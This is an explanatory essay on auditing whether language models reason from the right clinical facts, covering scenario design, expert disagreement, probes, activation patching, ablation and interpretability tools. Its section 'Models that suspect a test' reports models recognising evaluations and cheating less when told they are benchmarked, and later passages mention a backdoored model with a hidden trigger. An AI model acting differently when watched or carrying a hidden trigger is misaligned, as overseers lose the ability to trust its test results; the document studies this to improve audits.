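A classifier that only counts words must now give both flight notes the same score, and both plaster notes the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. One that reads word pairs could still learn that "she took" and "she had" indicate risk, so the auditor should also vary the order of the clauses. No rewriting will defeat every text classifier, because the answer has to be in the text, so the aim is to defeat simple ones.

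The notes should also match in length and style. Otherwise a probe can score well just by detecting where a note came from, as it could with the cases Basu and colleagues used. An auditor can avoid this by having each writer produce all four versions of a patient's note. She should also compare the versions for length, spelling mistakes, medical terms and the number of measurements. If the high-risk notes are on average twenty words longer, she should trim them or add irrelevant details to the others.

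Training a probe may take hundreds of notes, and few doctors will write that many, so the auditor will probably have a language model produce variants. An expert needs to check them, because a small addition can change a note's medical meaning. A model asked to make the flight more vivid might write that the patient walked up and down the aisle every hour, which weakens the decisive fact. It might also give her a swollen, painful calf, which adds 3 points to the lung score whether or not she flew. If the expert reads 60 variants chosen at random and finds no errors, up to about 5% of the rest could still be wrong. The expert should read all four core versions of each patient, because they are too important to sample. The variants should also come from a different model than the one under audit, since the audited model's own associations could shape the notes.

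Finally, the auditor should hold back whole families until she has chosen her probe or feature and written down her predictions. Holding back a few notes from the flight family isn't enough, because they are close copies of the others. A better test is a family about recent surgery, which adds 1.5 points to the lung score. In one version the patient had an operation three weeks ago, and in another her brother did. If the signal found in the flight family tracks clot risk, it should also distinguish these two.

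The held-back families should stay private as well. The welfare-benefit networks improved because their training cases resembled the dedicated tests. A developer who trained a model on published audit scenarios might likewise teach it the real rule, or might teach it only to handle patients with brothers.

### Models that suspect a test

Controlled notes can look artificial, and a model may detect this. Few real patients, for example, explain that their brother worked as usual. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, summarised its recent results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than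 the institute had expected.

An auditor can't assume that a model will take her scenarios for real cases. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of its runs of one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. The 96% comes from a single test and may not apply to a short medical note.

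Open models, the easiest to audit, now recognize tests too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model detects tests can differ substantially from how much it changes its behaviour in them. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their results, but telling them what it measured had a large effect, with correct and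 incorrect descriptions shifting the results in opposite directions.

A smaller experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

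For an auditor, then, the greater danger is probably that the model infers which fact she is testing. If a three-line note mentions a flight for no apparent reason, the flight is easy to identify as that fact. It stands out less if the note also includes irrelevant details, such as the patient's new job, her hay fever and a missed dental appointment.

Suspicion could create a false difference between the four versions if it is stronger in some than in others, but not if it is equally strong in all of them. If the model registers the brother's flight as odd, a probe might separate that version from the patient's own flight by detecting artificiality, and the auditor would mistake this signal for one of clot risk. She can look for the problem in the model's written reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a scoring guide that counts any explicit mention of testing or an artificial scenario,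 even a hedged one, as a sign of awareness. She could score the model's reasoning about every note this way and rewrite any version that scores higher than the others.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats stated suspicion as a lower bound, because models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time but don't clearly behave as though they were unaware. Methods that examine a model's internals can find more. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how an investigator at Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made, but cheema criticises the company for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An auditor could train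 a separate probe for test recognition and check that its readings are similar across the four versions.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters even when it is equal across scenarios, if the model reasons more carefully in tests. For example, it might consider immobility during the audit but rely on the word "flight" in a clinic. More realistic scenarios reduce this risk. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a filter that scores each step of a simulated test for realism and triggers a revision if the score is too low. It also describes a method that replays real user sessions and adds the test question at the end.

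An auditor can borrow the second idea by starting from real patient messages with identifying details removed. She changes one sentence and leaves the spelling mistakes and digressions in place. She should also run the model on unedited messages from patients who had been immobile and patients who hadn't. If the signal separates the edited messages but not the unedited ones, the signal may come from her editing, or from reasoning that the model uses only when it detects signs of a test.

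## When experts disagree, err or are outperformed

Suppose three doctors read the note about the breathless woman who took a ten-hour flight. Two think her doctor should consider a lung clot, and the third doesn't. The auditor needs a reference judgement, but she should find out why they disagreed rather than just go with the majority, because a two-to-one vote is weak evidence. If each doctor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority in a two-to-one split is also right 80% of the time, which is no better than asking one doctor.

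### Slips, ambiguous cases and real divisions

The third doctor may have made a slip, such as thinking the woman's brother took the flight. The auditor can give him the note again a week later, mixed with other notes, without telling him what his colleagues wrote. If he changes his answer, she corrects the record. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, used similar checks. Its experts explained in writing every step they marked wrong, labelled some solutions twice, and settled 255 disputed steps blind.

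Experts disagree on ambiguous cases because they fill gaps differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes three examiners who marked 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. On ten answers, their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the other five, all to the same question, were included, agreement fell to 0.36. In three of those five, the candidates reached the right result without citing the section of the law that decided it, and the marking rules didn't say how to handle this. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the others gave them 6 to 8.

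When experts disagree because a case or its instructions are unclear, the remedy is to rewrite them and ask again. For example, if a scenario includes a courier's right to send a substitute but omits whether the company has ever accepted one, lawyers may disagree only because they make different assumptions about the company.

If experts still disagree after the rewrite, the field is probably divided, as it was when eight specialists split evenly over MYCIN's use of penicillin alone. The auditor should then keep the split as the reference. She can't mark a model wrong for choosing either treatment, but she can check whether its choice depends on the facts each side considers important.

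*A Scientific Claim Stability Framework for Evaluating MRI Morphometry Pipelines* (2026) includes "expert disagreement" as a possible outcome of a review. Reviewers rate a scientific claim on plausibility and other criteria. Plausibility ratings of 1, 3 and 5 lead to that outcome, while three ratings of 3 would normally send the claim back for major revision. Both sets average 3, so an auditor who stored only the average couldn't tell them apart.

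### Correcting for chance

Kappa, the measure Militello used to compare her coders, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors judge the same 100 notes. Each says "consider a clot" for 50 of them, and they agree on 90. By chance, both would say yes 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would say no another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

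Now suppose nearly all the notes describe likely clots. Each doctor says yes to 93, and they again agree on 90. Chance agreement is now 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87, so kappa is only 0.23. Most of the doctors' agreement could have come from saying yes to almost everything.

This makes kappa hard to interpret when one answer dominates. When three electrical engineers reviewed 30 problem templates for EngTrace, they were unanimous on 27, yet kappa was only 0.365 because they had approved nearly everything. Gull and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance. An auditor can avoid most of the problem by using balanced scenario families, such as the flight family, in which two versions call for a yes and two for a no.

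### Engineers agreed less about steps than answers

An audit of reasoning needs experts to agree on reasons as well as answers, and agreeing on reasons is harder. In the main EngTrace study, five language models each solved 60 problems, and 15 engineers, three from each of five branches, labelled the solutions in their branch. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.966 for final answers, 0.880 for whether a solution had reached particular intermediate quantities, and 0.781 for individual steps.

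Some of the disagreement over steps probably came from slips or close calls. When engineers relabelled solutions, their agreement with their earlier labels was 0.828, not much higher than their agreement with one another.

Exam-style engineering problems favour agreement between experts because each has a calculable answer. Agreement was much lower in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), where a second panel of experts rescored 30 hospital cases. Its agreement with the original panel was 0.41 for the diagnosis and 0.31 for the reasoning.

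Three lawyers who all call a courier an employee may have different reasons, so an auditor should record whether they agree on the decisive fact separately from whether they agree on the answer. If one lawyer cites the courier's fixed hours and another cites the company's refusal to accept substitutes, the auditor can ask both to judge a version of the case in which the company accepts substitutes. This replaces a question about reasons with one about answers, on which experts probably agree more.

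She should also avoid asking experts only whether a model's reasoning is sound overall. In EngTrace, the correctness of the final answer predicted the engineers' verdict on soundness with an AUC of 0.974. That may have been reasonable, because 175 of the 178 wrong steps behind correct answers were calculation slips. But an expert who judges reasoning by its answer will miss a shortcut, because shortcuts usually produce correct answers.

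Experts can also all agree and be wrong, as doctors were about why glucose falls in bacterial meningitis. Gull and colleagues took two precautions that would suit an audit. They had each engineer solve a problem by hand before seeing the official solution, and they planted four defects in each branch's templates. All 15 engineers rejected all four. An auditor could add a few scenarios with known errors to check that her experts are reading closely.

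### Turning experts' criteria into scores

Labelling every step takes a lot of expert time. In *T-FIX*, Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025) tried to collect experts' criteria once and have a language model apply them to any number of explanations. They worked with ten experts on seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 raises the risk of rapid progression and death.

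The evaluating model splits an explanation into separate claims, gives 0 to any that the data don't support, and compares the rest with the criteria. A claim scores 1 if it belongs to a group that fully captures a criterion, 0.5 if the match is partial and 0 if there is no match. The explanation's score is the average across all claims. Suppose a model explains a sepsis prediction by citing the patient's high temperature, fast heart rate, "advanced age" and visible distress. The temperature and heart rate together satisfy a standard criterion, so they score 1 each. The vague "advanced age" scores 0.5, and the distress scores 0 because nobody recorded it. The explanation therefore scores 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625.

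Experts agreed with the scores most in fields with well-defined criteria, such as physics and psychology. The evaluating model's instructions needed more work for medicine, because a clinical claim often depends on several symptoms together. In a separate check, pairs of machine-learning PhD students judged the system's output. They agreed most on politeness (0.66) and emotion (0.62) and least on sepsis (0.35). Agreement on the two cosmology tasks (0.41 and 0.49) was no higher than on heart monitoring or gallbladder surgery, so the evidence is stronger for psychology than for physics.

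The experts may also have contributed less to the criteria than one would expect from the method. A language model drafted each list of criteria from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of it unchanged. This may be because the drafts were good, but an expert who starts from a plausible list may not notice what is missing.

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the scores models received for their explanations and their accuracy. One task was to identify supernovae and other objects from their changing brightness. GPT-5.2's explanations sounded like an astrophysicist's and scored 0.845 on average, but it classified only 24% of the objects correctly.

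T-FIX also scores only what a model writes. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark from the same group, came closer to an audit by scoring the parts of an input that explanation methods identified, such as regions of a surgical image. It found that popular methods matched the experts' knowledge poorly. Neither benchmark examines activations, but an auditor could draw candidate decisive facts from their criteria.

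### Scoring against a panel's spread

*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a medical school test that keeps expert disagreement in the score. Each question gives a student a case, a possible diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information. The student rates how the information affects that option on a scale from −2 to +2. A panel of experienced doctors, usually 10 to 20, answers the same questions separately.

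An answer's credit is the number of panel members who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose a woman is breathless, the proposed diagnosis is a chest infection, and the new information is that she took a ten-hour flight. If nine doctors choose −1, three choose −2 and three choose 0, a student gets full credit for −1, a third for −2 or 0, and nothing for +1 or +2.

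The script concordance test resembles an audit scenario because it asks how one fact changes a judgement, but its scoring rewards caution as well as good reasoning. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed an earlier test and found that someone who always chose the midpoint would have outscored most of the students who used the scale properly, because answers near the middle earn more on average than answers at the ends. The researchers concluded that nobody should use this scoring method. It can also give contradictory answers similar credit. If eight doctors choose +1 and seven choose −1, the two answers earn 1 and 0.875.

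The choice of panel affects scores too. *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students* scored the same 985 students against different panels of 20. The median score was 69.1 against trainee doctors, 67.1 against less experienced physicians and 65.4 against experienced ones. These differences are small but could matter near a pass mark.

The method is still in use. *Pain Management in Older Adults*, a 2026 study, scored its participants against 13 geriatricians. An auditor could borrow the question format and ask only whether a fact makes the judgement more likely, less likely or neither. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* reports that Lineberry and colleagues recommended a three-point scale of this kind. The auditor should also calculate the score a model would get by always answering "neither".

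Scoring answers against the spread of a panel's answers has a more basic limit, because nobody can score higher than someone who always picks the panel's most popular answer. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 63.6% and 58.5% on script concordance questions, below senior trainees and fully qualified physicians. Yet epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which o1 outperformed physicians on a range of hard diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. Both results may be right, since the tests measure different things. But a model that reasoned better than the panel would lose marks on a concordance test whenever it disagreed with the panel's most popular answer.

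### When a model outscores the experts

In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on four written biology tests. The model outscored every expert who had taken them, except one who had answered only two questions, both in their own field. Its results on tasks that required using software were strong but less conclusive. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described that newer model as highly capable but found no distinct step up in biology.

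Despite these results, experts can still teach the models something. GPT-5.5 got 52.0% on the virology test and 53.2% on a test of very rare knowledge, so the experts who wrote the questions could still supply many answers that it couldn't. Many of the experts who took the tests answered only some of the questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in such comparisons had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no help from colleagues or language models. A biologist who builds an audit scenario from her own experiment has far more time and knows the case better.

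Still, the gap between experts and models is closing. Donoughe, in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, argues that once models outperform the best scientists, experts will no longer be able to supply correct test answers. Zhang and colleagues think the field is already reaching the point where experts can't reliably judge model outputs. Donoughe also argues that scientists tend to overestimate how much they agree with one another and how hard it is to write down what they know. If he is right, interviews can capture more tacit knowledge than sceptics expect, but auditors shouldn't take an expert's word that "everybody in the field" would agree.

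One alternative to expert judgment is to use experimental results as the reference answers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which asks a model to estimate the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The reference answers are 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model can't have read them. The set is small enough that guessing by coin toss would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time.

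Another approach is to use tasks that people can check but might not be able to do. For example, a mathematician can verify a proof she would never have found. Donoughe favours both approaches but points out that neither works for a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to become clear. A correct prediction or a valid proof also doesn't show an auditor what the model relied on to produce it.

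Experts can also judge a model's steps instead of its answer, but this is difficult too. Gull and colleagues took 60 correct solutions and misstated one rule or formula in each without changing any numbers. Four language models acting as judges labelled at most about a third of these steps as errors. Human engineers might do better, but the study doesn't report how they did on this set. The steps a model writes down may also not be the ones its answer depends on.

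Audits have an advantage here because experts often need to supply only a comparison. A doctor who is worse than the model at diagnosing lung clots can still know that a patient's risk doesn't rise because her brother, who lives in another town, took a flight.

### Whether a model should reason as experts do

An auditor might find that a model diagnoses clots more accurately than doctors, but by a method no doctor recognises. People disagree about whether to count this as a fault.

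The case for familiar reasoning is that people can foresee where it will fail. Doctors in the Bay Area meningitis outbreak could see why the usual question about travel no longer worked, because they knew what travel was a proxy for. Nobody knows which change will make an unfamiliar method fail, and its past accuracy is little help because that change hasn't happened yet. Havaldar and colleagues argue that clinicians and scientists need reasoning they can check against the established principles of their field, and that unverified reasoning is itself a safety concern.

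The opposing view is that a method can be sound even if experts don't use it. EngTrace shows how easily an audit could penalise such a method. The benchmark gives credit for reaching the intermediate quantities in the official solution, so a correct solution that took a valid shorter route scored only one third. When engineers reviewed quantities that the automated judge had marked as missing, they found in a third of their readings that the model's route didn't need them. Experts' methods are also a doubtful standard. Family doctors don't follow the approved order of diagnosis, and MYCIN did well partly because it never left out a rare disease that a human specialist might forget.

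The opposing view is probably right about what counts as an error, but the case for familiar reasoning is a good reason for caution. How much weight each deserves also depends on the field. A court has to give reasons that the law recognises, so a legal argument may be bad just because it is unfamiliar. A cell's response to a drug, however, doesn't depend on how a biologist or a model predicted it.

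An auditor who accepts that sound reasoning may be unfamiliar can still make several kinds of claim.

| Audit finding | Is it still a fault? |
|---|---|
| The model ignores a fact that must matter | Yes, if nothing else in the scenario settles the answer |
| The model relies on a fact that cannot matter | Yes, if evidence or logic rules the fact out, and not only custom |
| The model's explanation names a fact that its answer doesn't depend on | Yes, because it misleads the user even if the answer is right |
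| The model lacks a concept that experts use, or takes steps in a different order | No, but it is a reason to test more unusual cases |

A good model could ignore the flight if the note included a scan that ruled out a clot. A model's predicted risk of a clot might also rise with a detail that doctors consider irrelevant, such as the patient's job. The auditor should check patient records before calling this a shortcut, because the job might involve sitting still for ten hours a day, which could raise the risk.

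## Testing the model's internals against the scenarios

Once experts have agreed on a set of scenarios, an auditor can test whether the model internally represents the experts' distinction. Researchers have tested the main steps separately, but the combined sequence below is a proposal. The numbers in the breathless patient example are invented.

### The claim and the pass mark

The auditor first writes down a falsifiable claim, in this case that the model advises considering a lung clot because the patient herself has recently been immobile, not because her note mentions a flight.

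She also decides how to measure the model's answer. The simplest way is to ask for a yes or no. Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate word a score called a logit. Subtracting the logit of "no" from the logit of "yes" gives the logit difference, which is positive when the model favours "yes". Free text is harder to score. Basu and colleagues got their 45% detection rate for Qwen by searching its answers for urgent phrases. The search could miss advice worded in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and a refined search raised the rate to 73%.

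Suppose the auditor has 100 families of four notes. One family has a note where the patient took a long flight, one where her brother took it, one where the patient had a leg in plaster, and one where her brother did. Other families use different causes of immobility, such as a coach journey and a week in bed with a bad back. The auditor uses 60 families to find a signal in the activations and the other 40 to test it. A family passes if the signal is stronger in both notes where the patient was immobile than in either note where her brother was.

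A random signal would pass one family in six. A signal that detected only the patient's own flight would pass one in three, because it would always put that note first and would put the plaster note second a third of the time by luck. The auditor might therefore require 27 passes out of 40, the smallest number for which the 95% confidence interval (the range of underlying pass rates reasonably compatible with the result) lies entirely above half.

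### Recording activations

The auditor runs the model on all 400 notes and saves its activations at every layer. She can average them over the whole note or take them from the last word of the prompt, just before the model answers. Basu and colleagues averaged for their probes and used the last word for patching. The last word is probably better for this audit, because an average keeps traces of every word in the note, which makes it easier for a probe to succeed by detecting wording.

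The researcher must later change the same activations she reads. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that the standard code for one type of model returns two quantities, and that a researcher who saves only one of them gets activations from a layer too early. The code gives no error, so she could probe one set of activations and alter another without noticing.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1:

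p = σ(w · h + b)

*h* is the list of activations from one note, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *w · h* is the sum of each activation times its weight. The constant *b* is added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into *p*, the probe's estimate of the probability that the patient was immobile. For example, with two activations of 3 and 1, weights of 1 and −0.5, and a constant of −1, the total is 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until *p* is high for the notes labelled immobile and low for the rest.

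A simpler option is the difference-of-means direction:

d = μ₁ − μ₀

The auditor averages the activations over all notes where the patient was immobile (μ₁), does the same for the other notes (μ₀), and subtracts to get a direction, *d* = μ₁ − μ₀. She then scores a new note with activation *h* by *d · h*. The method has no weights to train, so it is less likely to overfit a small set of notes. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave when it saw a hidden trigger. This method detected the triggered behaviour with an AUC of over 0.99, using a direction built from the answers "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous.

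The auditor should not use the 40 test families for training or for choosing the layer. A model with 28 layers gives her 28 chances to find a good score by luck, so choosing the layer that scores best on the test families would inflate the result.

### Controls

To interpret a good score, the auditor needs to know how well a probe could score without the distinction. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has trained on test questions, requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. In an audit, this classifier is the text baseline. If the baseline passes 25 of the 40 families and the probe passes 30, most of the probe's success may come from wording.

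Basu and colleagues list random features and random directions among their controls, but no text baseline. Their probe reached an AUC of 0.954 at layer 3 of 28, close to its best score of 0.982 at layer 23. The model has had little opportunity to reason about a patient's condition by layer 3, so the high score there is one more reason to suspect that the wording of the cases revealed much of the answer.

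The auditor should also score the 40 families with a thousand randomly chosen directions or features. If fifty of those directions or features reach the pass mark, the notes must differ in some broad way, such as length, that affects many parts of the model.

A control task tests whether a probe does well only because it can learn any labels it is given. The auditor trains the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels and subtracts its accuracy from the original probe's. The difference is called selectivity. Arbitrary labels work best when they follow a pattern that the probe might be exploiting. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched in. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting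 position. In one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

In the flight families, the equivalent pattern is the sentence template. The auditor could give every note containing "she took" one random label and every note containing "her brother had" another. If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may be recognising templates.

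### Notes where wording and fact come apart

An overall AUC can hide a narrow signal. A signal that detects only the patient's own flight ranks the note about her flight above both notes about her brother, but ranks the note about her plaster cast against those two at random. Its AUC is therefore 0.75, which looks good even though the signal doesn't detect the cast.

The auditor should separately compare the note about the patient in plaster with the note about the patient whose brother flew, because a signal for immobility and a signal for the word "flight" rank them in opposite orders. The signal for the patient's own flight can't distinguish them, so its AUC on this comparison is 0.5.

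### Changing the activations

To find out whether the model uses the signal, the auditor copies activations from one run into another. She can express the result as a normalized patching effect:

E = (M_patched − M_base) / (M_source − M_base)

*M* is the measured answer, here the logit difference. *M_base* is its value in the run that receives the activations, *M_source* is its value in the run that supplies them, and *M_patched* is its value in the receiving run after the activations are copied. Suppose the logit difference is −1 when the brother flew and 3 when the patient was in plaster. If copying activations from the plaster run into the brother's run raises the logit difference to 2, the effect is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 0.75, which means the patch moved the answer three-quarters of the way from *M_base* to *M_source*.

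If the two notes produce nearly the same answer, the denominator is close to zero and a small shift looks like a large effect. With logit differences of 1.0 and 1.1, a shift of 0.2 gives an effect of 2. The auditor should report such families separately, because a model that gives the same answer to both notes may be ignoring the decisive fact.

She should also copy as little as possible, because replacing all the activations at the last position may transfer everything the model has computed about the plaster note, including its answer. Barez and colleagues describe copying only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction. Copying that part from the plaster run into the run about the brother's flight is a good test, since the plaster note contains no flight. If the model's answer then shifts towards considering a clot, the model probably uses the copied signal as a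 sign of risk whatever caused the immobility. This result still wouldn't be conclusive. Jiang notes that earlier research found that a patch can change an answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

These tests also need to be compared with random changes. Besides Qwen, Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B, an open model with 33,732 medical concepts built into one of its layers. Suppressing the concepts most associated with a hazard corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed in the physician's cases, while suppressing randomly chosen concepts corrected 26. Their best result with Qwen came from the strong push that corrected 19 of 79 misses, but they ran out of computing time to test a random push at the same strength. At half that strength, a random push did more harm than good, so the direction they chose probably mattered.

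### Why one ablation is not enough

Ablation tests whether the model needs the signal. The usual method deletes the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

where *ŵ* is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1. If the answers get worse, researchers conclude that the model needed the information, and if nothing happens, they conclude that it didn't.

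Jiang shows that neither conclusion is safe. Suppose a layer stores the patient's immobility twice and the probe reads only the first copy. If the model's answer depends on the second copy, deleting the first won't change the answer, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use immobility. Jiang deleted the probe's direction in small models doing simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits contained an odd number of ones, and then trained a new probe on what was left. In one case, the first probe was 98.7% accurate and the new one was 98.8% accurate.

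Jiang's remedy is to delete a direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then deletes the same number of random directions and compares the loss of accuracy. In this test, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% for random deletions. In one case, deleting a single direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole set removed almost all of it.

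These tasks are far simpler than judging a patient, and deleting dozens of directions from a medical model could also remove related information, such as whether the patient is ill at all. But the check requires only one extra probe, so an auditor should still run it. She should also test several layers, because in every pretrained model Jiang studied, the probe worked best several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage.

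### What the results support

| Finding | Probe | Changes to the activations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction apparently absent | Does no better than the text baseline | Uninformative, since there is no signal to change | This probe did not find the distinction at this layer |
| Present but apparently unused | Passes | Affect the answer no more than random changes do | The model holds the information, but its answer probably depends on something else |
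| Present and used | Passes | Move the answer as predicted, and more than random changes do | The claim holds for cases like these |
| Right output with a shortcut inside | May pass or fail | Changing the signal for "flight" moves the answer, but changing the signal for immobility does not | The model gets ordinary notes right by relying on the shortcut |

The top row is the easiest to misread, because a failed probe doesn't prove that the distinction is absent. *Excess Separability* notes that a negative result shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the chosen point. The model might represent immobility in a more complicated form, at another layer or at an earlier word, or the auditor might have had too few notes. She can test her set-up by training the same kind of probe on something the model almost certainly represents, such as the patient's sex. If that probe also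 fails, the problem is in her set-up.

The model's answers also help interpret a probe that finds nothing. If, across many families, the model recommends considering a clot in both notes where the patient was immobile and in neither of the others, it must be distinguishing the two pairs somehow, and the probe has missed whatever the model uses.

### Counting families

Suppose 30 of the 40 test families pass. The pass rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 60% to 86% by the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. The auditor's pass mark was 27, so the signal qualifies.

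She counts the 40 families rather than their 160 notes because the four notes in a family share a patient, a writer and most of their words, so whatever causes an error in one is likely to affect the others. If the model got 120 of the 160 notes right, the same formula would give an interval of about 68% to 81%, which is too narrow because it treats the notes as independent. If results within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the 160 notes carry about as much information as 64 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 63% and 84%. Counting each family once avoids having to estimate that correlation.

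Forty families are enough to show that the signal works more often than not, but a hospital would probably want a stronger result. An auditor who kept seeing a 75% success rate would need about 320 families to show that the true rate was above 70%. She should also look at which families failed. If all ten failures involve coach journeys, the model has a specific gap that can't be seen in the 75% average.

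### SAE features

The labels on SAE features are often poor, so an auditor who finds a feature called "immobility" may still need the probe. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers each judged about 100 features from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, by hand, and software extended their judgements to all 16,384. By this method, only 45 to 51% of the features had an explanation that matched what activated them. That range is rough, because the software's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful set. Checked against the same careful set, fully automatic scoring had a worse problem, accepting 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern as well explained.

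A well-labelled feature can still miss cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checking whether the feature activated on them too. Of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. That is only 6%, but the study had already excluded most features as too rare or too dependent on long passages, and larger SAEs did worse on average. A feature labelled "immobility" might activate on flights and plaster casts but not on a week in bed, and the auditor could mistake this gap in the SAE for a gap in the model.

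Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs are the wrong tool when researchers already know what they are looking for. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which SAE features added nothing to an ordinary probe. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts nobody has named. For an audit, this suggests using a probe for the decisive fact, which the doctor has already named, and SAE features to search for shortcuts she didn't think of. If a feature for formal medical language is active whenever the model recommends considering a clot, the auditor has a new shortcut to test.

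### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. One tool that Barez and colleagues describe replaces part of each layer with an approximation made of readable features, then draws a graph for a single prompt. For the patient in plaster, the graph might lead from "leg in plaster" through "unable to walk" to "blood clot". Such a graph comes closer to describing the model's reasoning than a probe's score does.

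However, the graph describes the approximation and may cover only part of what the original model does. It can have so many connections that researchers must remove or merge most of them before anyone can read it. A missing link between immobility and clots might therefore mean that the model doesn't make the connection, that the approximation lost it, or that researchers removed it. A graph drawn for one note may not hold for the next, so the auditor would have to compare graphs across whole families.

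*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applied circuit tracing to probes and found features that affected a probe's score but not the model's output. Removing about 168 of them moved one probe's score from −0.47 to 2.40 and changed none of the outputs. This is direct evidence that a probe can rely on information the model's answer doesn't depend on.

### Models that describe activations

The investigator model in Barez's agenda would answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes working models of this kind. An auditor could give one the activations from a clinical note and ask whether the patient had been immobile, instead of training a probe.

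The oracle may, however, reconstruct the note from the activations and answer from that, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better method answered 64% correctly from activations, and the same model given only the text also scored 64%. With Ministral, the text alone did better, by 68% to 61%. In further experiments, the describing model often supplied facts that it had learned and the model under study hadn't. An oracle that reports "this patient is at risk of a clot" may likewise have recovered the flight from the activations and inferred the risk itself.

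Oracles can also fail to report information that is present in a model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to keep a secret word, such as "moon", while giving hints about it. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time in the clearest condition. An oracle trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, even though probes could still find the word inside the oracle. So an auditor who trains an oracle on the model under audit could make it less likely to report what she is looking for.

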